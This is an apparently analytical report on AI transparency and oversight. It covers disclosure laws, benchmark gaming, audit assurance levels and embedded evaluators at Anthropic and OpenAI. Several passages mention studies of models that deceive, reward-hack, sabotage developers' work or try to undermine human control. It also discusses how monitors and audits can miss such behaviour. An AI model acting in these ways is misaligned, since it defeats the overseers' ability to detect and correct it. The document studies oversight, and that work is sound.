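A ratio can reveal the number behind it. If a company reported that its model was 1.6 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B, anyone could multiply the 14,856 steps from Google DeepMind's program by 1.6 and get about 23,800. Only the combination of layers, width and loops would stay secret. A company that wanted to keep the depth secret too could report a range, such as one to two times Gemma's depth, but outsiders would then miss a rise from 1.1 to 1.9 times.

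Some information, such as a description of how a company trains its models, can't be reduced to a ratio or a range. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine such material privately and publish their conclusions. A company could show its most sensitive files to only part of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. They also note that thieves have stolen research from at least two leading AI companies, so the auditor's security matters too.

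### Copying a model through its reasoning

A model's raw chain of thought is valuable to competitors because they can use it to teach a weaker model to reason. In DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition after being trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. A model of the same size scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. In 2024, OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model.

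The raw text can also be dangerous. A model asked about a toxin might write out how to make it while deciding to refuse. The user would see only the refusal, but a published transcript would include the recipe.

Both objections apply mainly to publishing large amounts of reasoning for everyone. An evaluator can learn a lot from 3,000 transcripts, less than half a percent of the number of examples DeepSeek used. The developer can let the evaluator read them only on the developer's machines and forbid copying or training on them. Terms like these would make sense for Davies and Bearman's vetted readers.

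Someone still has to decide who qualifies as an outside reviewer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors. Under such a programme, a company might still choose its own auditor, but only from those accredited.

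### Gaming the published measures

Companies have a reason to improve a published number even if what it measures stays the same. They can also make a disclosure useless by including too much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Stanford, reports that after new food allergen rules, more products listed sesame as an ingredient, because producers were less likely to face a penalty for reporting too much than too little. An AI provider could similarly bury an important change to a classifier among hundreds of trivial log entries.

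Keeping part of a test private makes gaming easier to detect. An evaluator could write 400 questions, publish a randomly chosen half and keep the rest private. If a model answered 95% of the public questions correctly but only 80% of the private ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer might have tuned the model to the public questions, or the training data might have included them by accident.

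Private questions don't stay private forever, because a provider can store every request it receives. The evaluator has to replace them regularly, but replacing them all at once would make results impossible to compare over time. If the evaluator replaced 100 of the 400 each quarter, it could still compare consecutive quarters using the 300 questions they share. An outsider also needs permission to run the test, and some providers' terms don't allow it.

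Auditors can be harder to game than a fixed public test because they can follow up on a suspicious result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones the company picked.

### Rivals who stay silent

A company that reports a weakness may lose customers to a rival that has the same weakness but doesn't report it. Brundage and colleagues warn that less careful developers can make the same claims as careful ones while spending less on safety. Buyers who can't tell the difference have no reason to pay for the extra care.

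A shared set of questions makes it easier to see what a company hasn't disclosed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses the same questions for every company and publishes their answers with the reasons for each score. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, OpenAI names GPTBot as the program it uses to collect web pages and explains how website owners can block it. The graders award a point for this and explain why. A reader can then check whether another company answered the same question.

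Asking companies the same questions doesn't help much if they can answer in general terms. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question about how organisations measure risk. One organisation answers that it tracks measures such as how often its systems flag outputs and how performance differs between demographic groups. It gives no values, so a reader can't tell whether the organisation is doing better or worse than last year.

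Customers and insurers could also reward disclosure. Some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI because they can't estimate the risk. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply some of the missing data, and they recommend that governments require audits when buying AI systems, especially for health and defence. If enough buyers insist, a company has a reason to disclose even if its rivals don't.

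### Why a disclosure law can fail

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes three gaps that can stop a disclosure law from working. Its argument about training data also applies to other facts about process.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes copyrighted material, but it gives an author no way to ask whether a company used her particular book. Similarly, a rule requiring providers to publish each model's release date would not tell a hospital whether the provider had changed the system since then.

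The enforcement gap arises when a rule requires disclosure but regulators lack the means to make companies comply accurately. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* compares AI disclosures with US food labels, which have often inspired them. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of the labels misstated vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

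AB 2013 has similar problems. It puts no particular agency in charge of enforcement, which would probably rely on California's unfair competition law, where the maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation. A full disclosure could also help a copyright holder sue. Suppose a vague answer carries a 10% chance of one penalty, while a full answer adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a $10 million copyright case (both probabilities and the size of the case are invented). On average, the vague answer would cost the company $250 and the full answer $100,000.

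The impact gap remains when people get accurate information but nothing changes. Federal home loans in the US come with 50 different disclosure forms, too many for most borrowers to absorb. Even customers who understand a disclosure may have no better product to switch to. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway. The paper proposes writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for everyone else.

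Much of the paper's evidence comes from food and finance, so it shows how disclosure can fail, but not how often AI disclosure fails. Some facts about process are also much easier to check than facts about training data. For example, a customer can test whether a named model snapshot is still available.

### What the law requires

By late 2026, laws in Europe and California required large developers to document their models and safety procedures, but still did not give customers a reliable way to identify the exact system answering their requests.

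The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give some information to companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of their training data. Free and open-source models have some exemptions. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a documentation form for process facts such as the model's architecture, size and training. The form indicates which facts go only to authorities and which also go to companies building on the model, so an ordinary user sees much less than a regulator.

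Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. They publish summaries only where these are necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can therefore check a claim much more easily than the public can, but it hasn't necessarily tested every model.

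California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks and explain any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

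California's SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how they are carrying out their frameworks, which gives their claims on these subjects some legal weight. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing those secrets, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives information that the public does not, including summaries of risks from companies' internal use of their models.

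New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

| Rule | Process information | Who sees it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
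| EU AI Act and Code | Architecture, training process, safety framework and model reports | Mainly regulators, with some information for companies building on the model and summaries for the public | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| California AB 2013 | A summary of the training data | The public | No designated agency, though the attorney general could investigate |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports, and risks from internal use | The public sees the first two, and the Office of Emergency Services sees the third | The attorney general can investigate, but the law does not require an outside test |
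| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and reports of serious incidents | The public sees the framework, and the state receives the incident reports | The state, from January 2027 |

Companies can use one document for several of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its published framework under SB 53 and also covers the EU Code. This saves work, but readers can't tell from OpenAI's description of its procedures alone whether staff follow them.

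The laws also differ in which risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU Code fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act only partly cover them. They also judge that the Code partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, and that the two state laws don't cover them at all.

None of this lets a hospital determine which version of a system it is using. SB 53 requires a new report after a substantial modification, but a provider might not regard a change to a classifier as substantial, even if it mattered to radiologists. Under the EU rules, a hospital that built its own software on the model might be entitled to some documentation, but the documentation would not prove which snapshot of the model answered in October.

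States can also act after something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would never publish, but for many users those records would come too late.

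### How much should companies have to show?

The venture capital firm a16z wants mandatory disclosure to be short. Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposes a fact sheet listing a model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the company's location, links to its terms, and perhaps results on well-established benchmarks. Only developers of base models would have to publish one, and they would update it if they learned that an important item had changed.

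Perault's first main argument is that large companies have lawyers and policy staff to check every statement, while a startup may have neither and could face penalties for a mistake. His second is that the First Amendment limits what the US government can force companies to say. Courts are more willing to accept required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. In two cases he cites, a federal appeals court ruled against California laws that required internet companies to assess risks to children or report on their moderation policies. He thinks laws that require AI developers to speculate about future risks would fail for similar reasons.

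These arguments are much stronger against long risk assessments than against the small facts the hospital needs. A snapshot name and the date of the last change are factual, and a provider can copy them from its records. Perault's list leaves both out, but they would fit on his label. The cost to startups is also a weaker objection to SB 53, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

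The opposite extreme is "total research transparency," which the AI Futures Project includes in Plan A, its proposal for a US–China agreement to regulate advanced AI together. Anyone outside a company could see almost anything its researchers could see, including training code and architectures, and run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

The blog Planned Obsolescence argues for this from its author's recent experience leading work at METR on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which examined the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. METR had to write its questions in advance, and each one needed an obvious connection to that risk. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form other than text, and all four participating companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) said they did not use such architectures. But it could not ask a company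 to describe its whole training process and then follow up on anything surprising. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers. When more people saw the material, they raised points the group had missed.

With total transparency, nobody would have to guess in advance which facts would matter. Researchers at rival companies could also notice bad practices that a regulator wouldn't recognise. The author concedes that the drawbacks would be enormous, because companies would lose most of their intellectual property and the US would give up much of its lead over China. The proposal also depends on the agreement to stop a race. Without an agreement, publishing training methods could help the least careful developer catch up. McCandlish raises this objection even to much more limited disclosure.

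Brundage and colleagues choose a middle course in which auditors see private information and the public sees their conclusions. They argue that the public can't judge the most capable systems from public documents alone, because important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They describe four levels of assurance, or how confident an auditor can be:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine |
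|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system through an API, and some private documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some information about the models' internal workings, more private documents, and staff in several departments |
| AAL-3, high | Years | The models' internals and any other area of concern |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and management to detect deliberate deception |

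Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The two higher levels aren't yet feasible, which is a serious limitation because audits at the lower levels are much better at finding mistakes than at finding fraud.

Even an accurate audit can mislead if it covers the wrong system. The auditors might examine a public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company might change a filter the day after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company and to continue as its systems change.

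The three proposals serve different purposes. Perault's label would help someone choose a product, but would reveal little about its safety. Total transparency would let the most people look for problems nobody had thought of, but it needs an international agreement that doesn't exist. Auditing would be less demanding for companies than total transparency, but would leave the public dependent on a small number of experts.

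### What companies have agreed to since September

An embedded evaluator can investigate questions inside the company instead of testing only the finished model. If a model misbehaves, for example, the evaluator may be able to find out whether something similar happened during training. Anthropic included this kind of investigation in its 12 September 2026 commitment to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

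The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company. Accenture might still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than an organisation that has no other business with Anthropic.

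On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations.

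Not all of Anthropic's evaluators get these terms. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. METR is in the top tier and has similar publishing rights.

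On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine human control. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and also expects to test its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

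The published terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI show how much "embedded" can vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what internal risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Known limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and advance approval of the employees it can question freely |
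| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to explain limits | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions and missing evidence affect its conclusions |

Because of the limit on architecture, METR could not calculate the opaque serial depth of an Anthropic model from its design, even with access to many internal systems. It would need either an exception to the limit or the interviews that Redwood Research proposes.

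At OpenAI, the limits on interviews are a greater concern. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee. An employee who wanted to report a problem confidentially might therefore say nothing, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff that autumn.

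Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from having employees' mistakes reported as fact, but it also lets the company keep accurate remarks out of the report.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations and the questions they will study, but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

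The criticism is fair on the published terms, because few employees could do their jobs without reading internal messages or talking freely with colleagues. But Apollo's access goes well beyond what it had for Astra, when it worked with a near-final version of the model for three days.

### What METR's reviews have shown

Before it had staff inside Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. METR saw the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers who can't see a redacted passage can therefore learn whether an independent expert thinks the company had good reason to hide it.

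METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about another Anthropic risk report, drew on five redacted passages, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where this private evidence had influenced its conclusions, which helps readers separate the claims they can check from those they have to trust METR on.

The November assessment of research speed was a harder test of the arrangement because the finding was awkward for Anthropic. Its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, but METR reported that Anthropic's own models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic had provided scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, and according to McCandlish, METR had complete independence in reaching its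 conclusions.

Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw scores only for the public models could argue there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration, but that this was much harder to argue once scores for unreleased internal models were included. The quarterly reports on internal models that Greenblatt proposes could have made some of that evidence public earlier.

The assessment also gave outsiders a way to hold Anthropic to its own rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, judged from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to that threshold. Without METR's report, outsiders would have had much less to compare that analysis with.

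Readers can't check some of the most important reasoning. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is the evidence for how likely the acceleration is to continue. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion, and the public has no way to tell. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

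These reviews show that private access can produce findings that outsiders couldn't have reached and that a company might have preferred not to publicise. Other evaluators might be less independent, though. METR's reviews are also voluntary, so a company that disliked the findings could decline to invite METR back.

### When is a public statement enough?

A cheap public statement is enough if outsiders can test it with ordinary access and the evidence reveals little of value to a rival. For example, a developer might state how often a model snapshot refuses requests from a published set. This claim meets both conditions, because a hospital can send the same requests itself. An auditor's confirmation would help if the hospital suspected cheating, but for most purposes it would not be worth the cost.

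Outsiders need private access when the evidence exists only inside the company. Questioning a chatbot won't show whether graders saw a model's chain of thought during training, or how staff use an unreleased model. Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace some of this access, but only for claims precise enough for a computer to check. To answer an open question, such as whether the company has overlooked a risk, someone still has to read documents and talk to staff.

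Many claims need both a check by an evaluator and publication. For example, an evaluator would have to check the logs to confirm the share of training episodes in which graders saw the model's reasoning. Other researchers could compare that figure with those of other companies only if the company published it, rather than just including it in a confidential report.

How much checking a claim deserves also depends on how much harm it would do if false. A wrong release date might cause minor confusion, while a false claim that no model had tried to escape its controls could leave people unprepared for a disaster. Brundage and colleagues recommend higher levels of assurance for more worrying risks and for companies with stronger reasons to cut corners. An evaluator could therefore let customers check most version records and spend its limited time on training logs and internal models.

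Public version records also make private audits more useful. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds. Suppose an auditor approved a system in May and named its snapshot, system prompt version and classifier version. In October, a hospital using the system could compare these with the provider's public change log. If the classifier had changed, the hospital would know, without seeing the auditor's evidence, that part of the audit was out of date.
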